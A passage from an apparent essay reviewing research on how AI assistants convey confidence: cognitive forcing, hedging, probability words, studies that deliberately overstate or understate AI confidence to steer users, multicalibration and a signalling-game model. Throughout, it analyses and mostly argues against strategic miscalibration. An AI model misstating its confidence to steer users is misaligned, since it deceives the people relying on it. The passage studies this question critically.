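Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI help. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and by only one point overall, it must have lowered accuracy by about five points on the rest. The break-even calculation used for hedges then implies that forcing would help only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. This estimate is very rough because it relies on rounded averages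 and a non-significant overall difference, but it suggests that forcing, like hedging, may do more harm than good when the assistant is right nine times in ten. Unlike with hedging, a user who has been made to wait still gets the accurate figure in the end.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, though the experiment could have missed a modest difference. If a button works about as well as a compulsory wait, an assistant might as well use the button. The two immediate designs did not differ significantly either, so there is no sign that stating the AI's confidence was enough by itself.

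Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole swap right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated the forcing designs as more complex.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. The methods failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can make people more inclined to accept a machine's answer. Developers therefore can't assume that a pause or a question will make users more careful.

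### What to ask first

Asking for the user's judgment first may mainly protect people who already feel sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. The results also show a weakness of the method, because confident people can be wrong. An investor who is wrongly convinced that the friend's restaurant will succeed would also hold firm against a 90% forecast of loss.

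An assistant that asks the wrong question can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its answer to their replies. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by scheduling an installation after the deadline.

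People who had answered the assistant's questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct responses (76% compared with 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general. They accepted 60% of faults on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of other faults.

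People in the question group also felt that the assistant understood them better, which may be why they checked less. The tailored answers may have contributed too, since the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the questions. In the restaurant case, asking "How much does this friendship matter to you?" could have the same effect. If the assistant asked "How likely do you think you are to lose the money?", the user would give a judgment they could compare with the assistant's, though Zheng and colleagues did not test that kind of question.

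An assistant can also give the facts before the verdict. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first and were negative. They had much less influence on people who had already read other customers' reviews. A forecast of loss is negative, so it would probably have less influence if it came after the rent and the terms of the deal. But the assistant also chooses which facts to put first, and a one-sided list could sway the user in place of the verdict.

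### Saying what would change the forecast

An assistant can state its confidence together with a fact that would change it. For example, it could say that it would lower its 90% forecast to 60% if the friend had a signed catering contract that covered the rent. The user then knows what to find out and how much it would change the forecast.

The figures have to fit together. If the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that such a contract exists, its forecast without one must be about 93%, because

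0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% = 90%.

An assistant that mentioned only the 60% would make the investment sound safer than its own estimate implied. If it names a fact that would lower the risk, it should also say what the risk is without that fact.

The closest test of this method asked users to examine an AI's plans themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. After everyone had seen the plan and draft, one group was asked to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

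Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. It did significantly better than the what-if question, but neither differed significantly from no question. The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accuracy were less than half those of the group with no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful. The experiment gives no good reason to expect "What would change this?" to reduce overreliance, although an assistant that answers the question itself might have a different effect.

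### Pointing to the part most likely to be wrong

Uncertainty about an answer often comes mostly from one part of it. An assistant may be sure of a business's rent but unsure how many customers will come, and the user can't tell from a single figure of 90% which to check. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty in a study of 192 people, who answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. The wording of the AI's answers was the same in every group.

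The first display gave one percentage for the whole answer. The second was a diagram that linked a central claim to the points for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
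| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Claims and the relations between them | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading single words significantly increased agreement, although a warning should reduce it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display gave readers local reassurance, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Readers would be wrong to treat those words as safe, since a word's probability partly reflects how many other ways there were to phrase the sentence. A model can split probability between "costly" and "expensive" without being uncertain about the claim, and it can assign high probability to every word of a false claim.

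The diagram reduced outside checking without increasing agreement. People clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Of the 21 people who saw uncertainty information and checked nothing, 12 had seen the diagram. They may have felt that studying the diagram counted as checking, although every percentage in it came from the model they were supposed to check.

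None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. They also differed in appearance and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the results. The researchers did not calibrate the estimates, because they wanted to show users what current systems produce. Better estimates might have been more useful. Even so, pointing out a doubtful claim is not enough if the user then relies on the assistant to check it.

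In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of the same name that shows users what to check and how. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict. For most of these, it estimates the probability that the text lacks factual support and lists the least supported items first. Clicking an item opens a card that explains the possible error and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source.

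Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, based on the same kind of estimate. They could check only five statements before handing the text to an imaginary teammate. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of the five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better handover notes.

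U-Lens helped them choose what to check, but their judgments about whether the checked statements were correct did not improve significantly (72.5% right against 62.5%). The experiment also cannot show whether the better choices came from the ranking, the explanations or the finer marking.

Users took the main recommended step in only 43 of 90 checks, so they did not simply follow instructions. But six said that focusing on the marked items broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and another felt that part of their thinking "had been handed over". A tool that limits an answer's influence can therefore influence users itself by directing their attention. An assistant that names its weakest assumption can reduce that risk by adding that there may be errors elsewhere.

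### Openly holding back a view

An assistant could also say, "I have a view on this, but I'm not going to press it." The closest evidence comes from Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or sometimes withheld its advice. The researchers told participants that the AI advised selectively, but actually chose at random which advice to withhold. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had decided well.

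Holding back did not reliably reduce the AI's influence. People who considered themselves financially expert accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinion. Others tended to accept less. If the same happens with other decisions, an assistant that openly holds back will gain influence over confident users and lose it with the people who most want guidance. That could still be good, because exploratory evidence suggested that the self-described experts also made more accurate decisions.

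The experiment tested withholding advice, not stating a view without pressing it. An assistant that says "I think you'd lose the money, but I'm not telling you what to do" still gives the user its forecast. This avoids the main danger of silence, that the user goes ahead without a warning the assistant could have given.

### When silence and delay mislead

An assistant can also mislead by withholding its opinion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people in conversation draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If an assistant is 90% confident of a loss but lists only the rent and the terms of the deal, the user may wrongly conclude that it has no opinion or sees no serious danger. Like "it might fail", the omission can mislead the user about how confident the assistant is.

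A delay can make an answer seem more carefully considered than it was. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an assistant to start each reply. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many thought the delay meant the AI was deliberating, when the software was holding the answer back. A pause meant to weaken the assistant's influence could therefore strengthen it.

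The effect may not be general. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no detectable extra credit for longer waits when users watched the answer appear on screen. But long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions, which is another reason not to use delay to encourage thought.

A disclosure test can separate acceptable restraint from deception. The test is whether a user who learned exactly what the assistant had done would find that it had given them a false belief about its confidence. The table applies this test to an assistant that is 90% confident of a loss.

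| What the assistant does | Would the user find a false belief about its confidence? |
| --- | --- |
| Says "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" | Yes |
| Lists the facts without mentioning its forecast | Yes, if the user took its silence to mean that it had no strong view |
| Lists the facts and offers its forecast on request | Possibly, if the user assumed that a serious warning would have come unasked |
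| Pauses for 30 seconds and says it is still working | Possibly, if the user took the pause as a sign of care |
| Pauses for 30 seconds and says the pause is for the user to think | No |
| Asks for the user's estimate, then gives its own | No |

Buçinca and colleagues' waiting screen is a borderline case. It displayed "AI is processing the image", but the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. Participants who learned this would certainly have discovered that they had a false belief about what the system was doing. Whether they would also have discovered a false belief about its confidence depends on what they took the wait to mean. A developer can avoid the problem by labelling the pause honestly, for example with "You'll see the recommendation in 30 seconds. What would you choose?"

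Researchers could run the test on real users. After a conversation, they would ask people how likely the assistant thought a loss was, then show them its actual estimate and the reason for any delay or omission, and ask whether they felt misled. People might forgive an assistant that had misled them, so their guesses at its confidence would be better evidence than their answers about feeling misled.

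An influence can pass the test and still be unacceptable, because the test covers only beliefs about confidence. An assistant could accurately report 90% confidence and still steer the user by mentioning only the friend's failures, or by asking a question that makes one choice sound foolish.

### The restaurant answer rewritten

For the restaurant, waiting for the user to request the forecast is too risky, because they might invest without asking. The assistant should state its confidence at the start and limit its influence in the rest of the answer:

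> I think there's about a 90% chance that you'd lose this money. The weakest part of that estimate is the number of customers, which I had to guess. If your friend has a signed catering contract that would cover the rent, I'd lower the figure to about 60%, and without one I'd raise it to about 93%, so it's worth asking to see one. I'm not telling you whether to invest because I can't judge how much helping your friend matters to you or how well you could manage without the savings, not because I think the risk is small.

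The last two sentences keep the user from mistaking the assistant's restraint for doubt. Without them, "I'm not telling you whether to invest" might suggest that the decision was close. The answer also passes the disclosure test, since the user already knows how confident the assistant is and why it doesn't make a recommendation.

The assistant could ask for the user's estimate first, as long as it promised to give its own immediately afterwards. If the user said 40%, the assistant could give its own forecast of 90% and ask what the user knew that it didn't. A hedged forecast would hide the disagreement that prompts this question. The user might then mention that the friend's earlier restaurant was profitable, which would be a reason to lower the forecast to 82%.

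Some users will stop reading at "90%", and none of these experiments shows that the rest of the answer would prevent this, but the forecast they read will be accurate. Users who read on will find two questions that only they can answer, which are missing from an answer like "I'm not sure, but it might be risky."

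## Whether calibration applies to the assistant's words or to the belief they produce

An accurate figure can leave a user with an inaccurate belief. Suppose that people who hear "90%" from an assistant act as if it had said 99%, and people who hear "75%" act as if it had said 90%. If the assistant is 90% confident of a loss, saying "90%" is accurate but makes users too sure. To make them as sure as it is, the assistant would have to say "75%", which misstates its confidence.

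Calibration, as defined so far, compares how often claims are true with the confidence the assistant states. The same equation could apply to perceived confidence:

P(correct | perceived confidence = c) = c.

No assistant can satisfy both versions with these users. The accuracy argument for honest figures doesn't settle which version matters, because it assumed that users take a stated figure at face value. Without that assumption, users' beliefs have a better expected Brier score after "75%" than after "90%", which adds a penalty of 0.09², or 0.0081.

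### Correction and steering

An assistant that says "75%" to these users is making a correction, because it chooses its words so that their belief matches its own confidence. It would be steering if it wanted them to end up less confident than it is. Strategic hedging usually means steering, since its defenders worry that people would defer too much even to an accurate figure. But a developer could present the same hedge as a correction by claiming that users always hear more confidence than the assistant expresses.

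One test of that claim is what the developer would do if users heard too little confidence in the assistant's answers. A developer who wanted to correct the error would make the assistant sound surer, while one who wanted to steer users would leave the error alone because it already has the desired effect.

A developer can't tell from users' choices alone whether a stated probability needs correcting for how they read it. Someone who treats a 90% chance of loss like a 99% chance may have misread the figure, or may understand it and hate losing money. A lower figure would help the person who misread it, but it would trick the cautious person into a risk they don't want. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask users how likely they think the loss is.

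### When users read the figure differently

Correcting for users who over-read the assistant's figures misleads users who take them literally. Suppose half of users over-read the figures as described, and the other half take them literally. If the assistant says "75%", the literal readers' estimate is 15 points too low (75% instead of 90%). For those who also allow for the friend's earlier success, it is 22 points too low (60% instead of 82%).

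The table shows the resulting average loss, which under the earlier assumptions about stakes and break-even points is half the squared error times the $200,000 at stake. The figures also depend on the assumption that over-readers' beliefs rise steadily as the stated figure goes from 75% to 90%.

| Assistant says | Over-readers believe | Literal readers believe | Average loss per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
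| 90% | 99% | 90% | $405 |
| 86% | 97% | 86% | $298 |
| 75% | 90% | 75% | $1,125 |

If half of users over-read, the full correction costs nearly three times as much as stating the truth. It does better only if more than about 74% of users over-read. The best compromise is about 86%, which gives nobody the right belief but saves each user about $100 on average.

An assistant talking to one person could try to find out how that person reads its figures, but it would have to ask, and it could explain what the figures mean in the same conversation.

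### What people hear in probability words

An assistant that adjusts a probability to offset how readers misinterpret it has to state a false number. But words like "likely" have no fixed value, so the assistant can choose one by what readers take it to mean and still report its estimate honestly. To do this, it needs to know what probability readers attach to each word.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions of likelihood, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models' numbers put the expressions in the same order as people's and matched them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to be higher for the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people.

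If a model uses probability words in line with its own ratings of them, readers will infer a lower probability than the model assigns. A user told that a loss is "unlikely" would then be too reassured, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, by about two points on average, but that difference was borderline significant in one version of the test and not significant in the other.

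The human averages also show why words can't be calibrated without reference to readers. The probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. So if readers go by these averages, "You're unlikely to get your money back" conveys a chance of loss 15 percentage points higher than "You're likely to lose your money" does. The models' probabilities for the two words add up to about 96%, so a model might use the two sentences almost interchangeably even though its readers would interpret them differently.

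Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. A developer can't correct for how readers understand a model's words if the model doesn't use them consistently.

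*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some probability words but not others. According to *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (USC Viterbi, 2026), an article from Kejriwal's university, chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean 65%. The result is an unintended understatement of 15 points, which the model would have to correct by using a stronger word.

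In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research for human ratings of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. These ratings suggest which word to use. The table compares the ratings for some phrases with values that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, to best predict which answers were right.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
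| --- | --- | --- |
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "confident" | 90% | 84% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

An assistant that is 90% sure the user will lose the money should say it is "confident" they will, based on the probabilities people assign to these phrases. People would take "I think you'll lose it" to mean only about 63%.

The fitted values reflect how often answers with a given phrase were right, though Duan and colleagues describe them as the model's own confidence levels. The two may differ. The zero for "likely" can hardly hold in general and may rest on very few answers. If a model's "very likely" answers are usually wrong, a stronger phrase would mislead people more, even if they take "very likely" to express less confidence than the model had. A developer should therefore adjust the model's estimate for its past accuracy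 before choosing the words to convey it.

No single table matching words to confidence levels will suit everyone. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what confidence a model's hedged and unhedged answers conveyed, the average range was 47% to 69% in Italian, 39% to 61% in English and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Each language had only seven to ten raters, and some of the differences may come from the phrases, which weren't exact translations of one another.

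### What models know and what users think they know

Like the invented over-readers, real people can place too much confidence in a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants saw either multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or short trivia answers from GPT-4o. They couldn't see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers estimated from token probabilities.

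With the models' normal explanations, people's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Even perfect communication of that confidence would not have raised people's AUROC to 1, because the confidence itself does not perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues put its usual AUROC on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

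In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence and with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the normal explanations. This was a reanalysis, so nobody used a system whose wording was consistently accurate, but it is good evidence that accurate wording can correct readers' overconfidence in a model's answers. The correction came from saying "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, so it gives no reason to say "not sure" when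 confidence is high.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's beliefs but not the accuracy of their answers, because they knew too little to replace an answer they had reason to doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person with private knowledge about a friend's restaurant might do better.

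If a long explanation makes a forecast sound more certain than it is, the assistant can correct that impression without saying anything false by shortening the explanation and leaving the forecast unchanged.

### Overstating confidence to get advice used

The best-known experimental case for miscalibrated confidence argues for overstating confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) first collected data on how people use advice, using four tasks of 32 questions each, with between 49 and 79 participants per task. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income bracket from census data.

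Participants first marked an answer on a sliding scale, where the distance from the middle showed how sure they were. They then saw the AI's advice marked on the same scale and could adjust their own answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants this accuracy rate.

People made too little use of the advice. They left their answers essentially unchanged about half the time, and their final accuracy on the four tasks, between 74% and 77%, was lower than if they had copied the advice.

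From these data, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of behaviour with two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would change their answer at all, and another predicted by how much. Both used the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age and education. The researchers then looked for a way of altering the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If q is the AI's real confidence in the answer it recommends, and A = ln(q/(1 − q)) is the logarithm of the odds, the altered confidence is

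1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence people see is unchanged. A larger β raises the lowest confidence they can see. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 75% becomes 89% and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer always stays the same. The fitted β was large, so people saw fairly high confidence even for advice that was close to a coin flip.

In simulation, the altered advice raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave them the original or the altered advice. Accuracy rose on nearly all tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. Among British participants, the altered advice raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant in the American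 and British data combined.

Part of the benefit may have come from correcting an understatement of the advice's accuracy. In these later experiments the advice was right 90% of the time on paintings and 87% on cities, but the description suggests that the instructions still put its accuracy at about 80%. If so, telling people the true accuracy might have achieved some of the same gain, though the researchers didn't test that.

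A further experiment with 100 people suggests that the gain didn't depend on the information in the confidence figures. On the painting task, some participants saw the same near-certain confidence for every answer. After adjustment for differences in first answers, advice raised their accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 for the fitted function and 19.0 for the original advice. Each group had only 23 to 28 people, but the result fits the idea that stronger displays worked mainly by getting people to move towards good advice.

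Overstating confidence would do harm when the advice was wrong. The behaviour model predicted that people would be most likely to change their answer after confident but incorrect advice, since most had started out right. Overstatement still helped overall because the advice was right much more often than it was wrong.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user", and say that they aren't proposing a method for practical applications. They think a similar method could eventually be used, given an accurate enough model of human behaviour. Their data come from short tasks, and they assumed that people's habits stayed the same throughout. Users who noticed the exaggeration might start to discount it.

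### Where the simulation favours understatement

The same researchers describe a theoretical case in which an AI should understate its confidence. They assume that a person keeps their own answer unless the AI seems more confident, in which case they adopt the AI's answer and confidence. They also assume that someone knows exactly how reliable the person and the AI are.

Suppose a person says they are 80% sure but is right 96% of the time in such cases, while a calibrated AI is 85% sure. If the AI shows "85%", the person gives up a judgment that is right 96% of the time for one that is right 85% of the time. If it shows "79%", they keep their own. Vodrahalli and colleagues measure the outcome with logistic loss, which, like the Brier score, penalises misplaced confidence. In this example, the loss is 0.28 if the person keeps their answer and 0.42 if they adopt the AI's.

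Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting strategic hedging, because the understatement protects a judgment that deserves protection. But it still steers the person by making them believe the AI is less sure than it is. It also addresses the wrong error, because the person has understood the AI correctly but underrates their own judgment. The honest remedy is to tell them, "When you say you're 80% sure, you're usually right."

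The argument depends on a record of the person's past judgments. An assistant advising on the restaurant has none, and it would need evidence that this user's view of restaurants was more reliable than its own 90% forecast. If it had such evidence, it should lower the forecast itself. In the simulation, the opposite also applies to people who overrate their own answers, and the AI should often overstate its confidence to them.

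### When calibrated forecasts hide the best decision

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, set out to explain why miscalibrated advice might help. They proved that even perfectly calibrated confidence can leave a rational user unable to find the best decision rule. A user is rational in their sense if they respond consistently to confidence. For example, a user who would stay out of an investment at a given level of worry and a given forecast of loss would also stay out if either were higher.

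An invented example shows how this can fail. An assistant estimates the chance that each of 200 restaurants will fail, saying "60%" for half and "80%" for the other half. Half of the potential investors are already worried and half are calm.

| | Assistant says 60% | Assistant says 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm investors | 15 of 50 fail (30%) | 45 of 50 fail (90%) |
| Worried investors | 45 of 50 fail (90%) | 35 of 50 fail (70%) |
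| Everyone | 60 of 100 fail | 80 of 100 fail |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, and worried investors face more failures overall (80% against 60%). But among worried investors, the restaurants with the higher forecast of failure fail less often. That could happen if worried investors who hear "80%" are mostly reacting to a high rent, which the assistant has already included in its forecast, while those who hear "60%" usually know of a problem it has missed.

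At the earlier stakes of $50,000 to lose and $150,000 to gain, the break-even point is 75%, so worried investors should invest when the assistant says "80%" and stay out when it says "60%". No user who is rational in this sense would follow that rule. The best consistent rule is to invest only when calm and told "60%", which gives up an average gain of $10,000 in a quarter of the cases.

A hedge wouldn't help, because if the assistant said "40%" instead of "60%" and "60%" instead of "80%", worried investors would still get the higher forecast for the safer restaurants. The same is true of any adjustment that keeps the forecasts in the same order, including the function that Vodrahalli and colleagues used.

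Although the theorem is about a failure of calibrated confidence, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a stricter form of calibration as the remedy. Under this property, called multicalibration, forecasts are calibrated separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the assistant would say "30%" or "90%" to calm investors, and "90%" or "70%" to worried ones. Everyone could then stay out when the forecast is above 75%. The researchers prove that multicalibration makes the forecasts consistent with users' own confidence, which they call alignment, and that the forecasts stay calibrated overall.

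The assistant has to know how confident the user already is, which is another reason to ask for the user's estimate before giving a forecast. It must then treat that estimate as evidence about the restaurant. Lowering the forecast because a worried user might defer too much would be an adjustment for the user's reaction, not for evidence about the restaurant.

The evidence from people is more limited than the proof. In data from four tasks set by Vodrahalli and colleagues, confidence was nearly aligned only for the city photographs, which was also the only task where people with advice outperformed the advice alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about this comparison because the tasks differ in many ways. They later varied alignment directly in a card game with 703 participants and found that closer alignment was associated with better decisions (*Human-Alignment Influences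 the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025).

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) argue in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment should also make a good rule easier to learn. Without it, a learner may have to work out the best choice for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. Three of the four card-game groups had 52 combinations, from four levels of human confidence and thirteen of AI confidence. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only four cut-offs for the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own.

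The researchers measure the difference by regret, the total loss over T decisions compared with always using the best rule. With H human confidence levels and B AI confidence levels, regret can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T) without alignment. With perfect alignment, their method keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses.

They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed the outcome was more likely when the AI was more confident learned faster than one that didn't, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the census task, where the chance of the outcome often failed to rise with the AI's confidence. Because the learners were algorithms, the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would learn. The theory also assumes many similar decisions with known outcomes,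 whereas the investor has only one decision to make.

### Which departures from literal calibration the results support

The evidence best supports choosing words by how readers interpret them. Studies of probability words suggest that "likely" has no literal value, so this approach probably doesn't depart from literal calibration. If a developer finds that English speakers take "confident" to mean 90%, an assistant that is 90% sure can use it. The developer should check how readers interpret the word in each language and, when the decision matters, put a number beside it, because some readers will always differ from the average.

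Forecasts that take account of the user's own confidence are also well supported. Each is the assistant's best estimate given everything it knows, including what the user believes. Forecasts based on the same facts can therefore differ between users because their beliefs differ, even though this may look like telling people what suits them.

Altering a stated number is much harder to defend. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed that overstating confidence can improve the decisions of people who use good advice too little. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers too much and that accurate wording reduced this error. A developer who lowered every figure because of the second result would lead people like those in the first study to use good advice even less. Even where most users read too much confidence into a number, a false number misleads those who don't.

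None of this supports the inflated hedge. "I'm not sure, but it might be risky" would count as a correction only if people took it to mean a 90% chance of loss. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer, so a user who reads the hedge will probably think the assistant is much less than 90% confident.

If users might hear "90%" as certainty, the assistant can also describe the remaining 10%: "I'm confident you'd lose this money. Out of ten restaurants like this one, I'd expect about nine to lose their investors' money and one to make a profit." This reminds users who over-read percentages that success is possible, without misleading those who read them literally. None of these studies tested that wording, but researchers could easily do so by asking people afterwards how likely they think a loss is.

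## What happens when an assistant understates its confidence repeatedly

A single inflated hedge can spoil one decision, such as whether to invest in a friend's restaurant. A policy of inflated hedging also changes what users can learn from every later answer. Suppose that half of an assistant's answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 60% likely, and that a user working alone is right 74% of the time. If the assistant labels its answers honestly, the user can accept the 90% answers and work out the others alone. Their accuracy is then

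0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 74% = 82%.

Now suppose the assistant opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but...". The user can no longer tell strong answers from weak ones and has to treat them all alike. The user's best option is to accept every answer, which gives an accuracy of 75%, compared with 74% for working everything out alone. With the uniform hedge, the assistant therefore raises the user's accuracy by one point over working alone, compared with eight points when its labels are honest.

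The uniform hedge also backfires as a way to make people think. Users who believe it work everything out alone and do no better than someone without an assistant. If they understand the policy, they do best by accepting every answer unchecked, including the 60% answers they should have worked out themselves.

Hedging only some of the strong answers does less damage. Suppose the assistant hedges all of its 60% answers and some of its 90% answers:

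| Share of the 90% answers that it hedges | How often a hedged answer is right | User's best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 82% |
| Half | 70% | 78% |
| 87.5% | 74% | 75% |
| All | 75% | 75% |

Once the assistant hedges more than 87.5% of its strong answers, hedged answers are right more often than the user is, and the user no longer benefits from checking them.

These figures assume that the user is equally good at both kinds of question. People often struggle with the same questions as the assistant, which makes honest labels less useful. If the user alone is right on 84% of the questions where the assistant is strong and 64% of the others, honest labels give an accuracy of 77%, and the uniform hedge lowers accuracy by two percentage points instead of seven.

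An assistant can also understate its confidence by a fixed amount, such as by saying "75%" when it means 90% and "45%" when it means 60%. The answers remain distinguishable, so a user who learned to add 15 points would again be right 82% of the time. A user can't learn to correct a uniform hedge, because it makes every answer sound equally uncertain. The hedges that models add without prompting are already close to uniform, since in the test by Sadi and colleagues they separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

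### What a user can learn from a biased adviser

Economists study such problems as signalling games. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects them both. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and the receiver interprets each message correctly given how the sender behaves. If the sender sends the same message whatever it knows, as when an assistant hedges every answer equally, the receiver learns nothing from it.

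*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's. It shows that in equilibrium the sender reports only the range in which its information lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the sender's preferences become more similar to its own.

The model in Crawford and Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" fits an assistant that wants to protect users from deferring to it. Suppose the assistant wants users' estimate of the chance of a loss to be 15 percentage points below its own, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between what they believe and what it wants them to believe. Suppose also that its confidence in a loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and that users know all this. If users believed its exact figures, it would say "75%"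 when it was 90% confident. Users who knew this would add the 15 points back, which would give the assistant a reason to go lower still, so its exact figures can't remain credible.

The assistant can credibly convey only whether its confidence is above or below 80%. Users will estimate 90% if told "above" and 40% if told "below", the midpoints of those ranges. When the assistant is exactly 80% confident, its target for users' estimate is 65%, which is equally far from 90% and 40%, so neither message works better. At any other confidence level, the truthful message brings users' estimate closer to the assistant's target.

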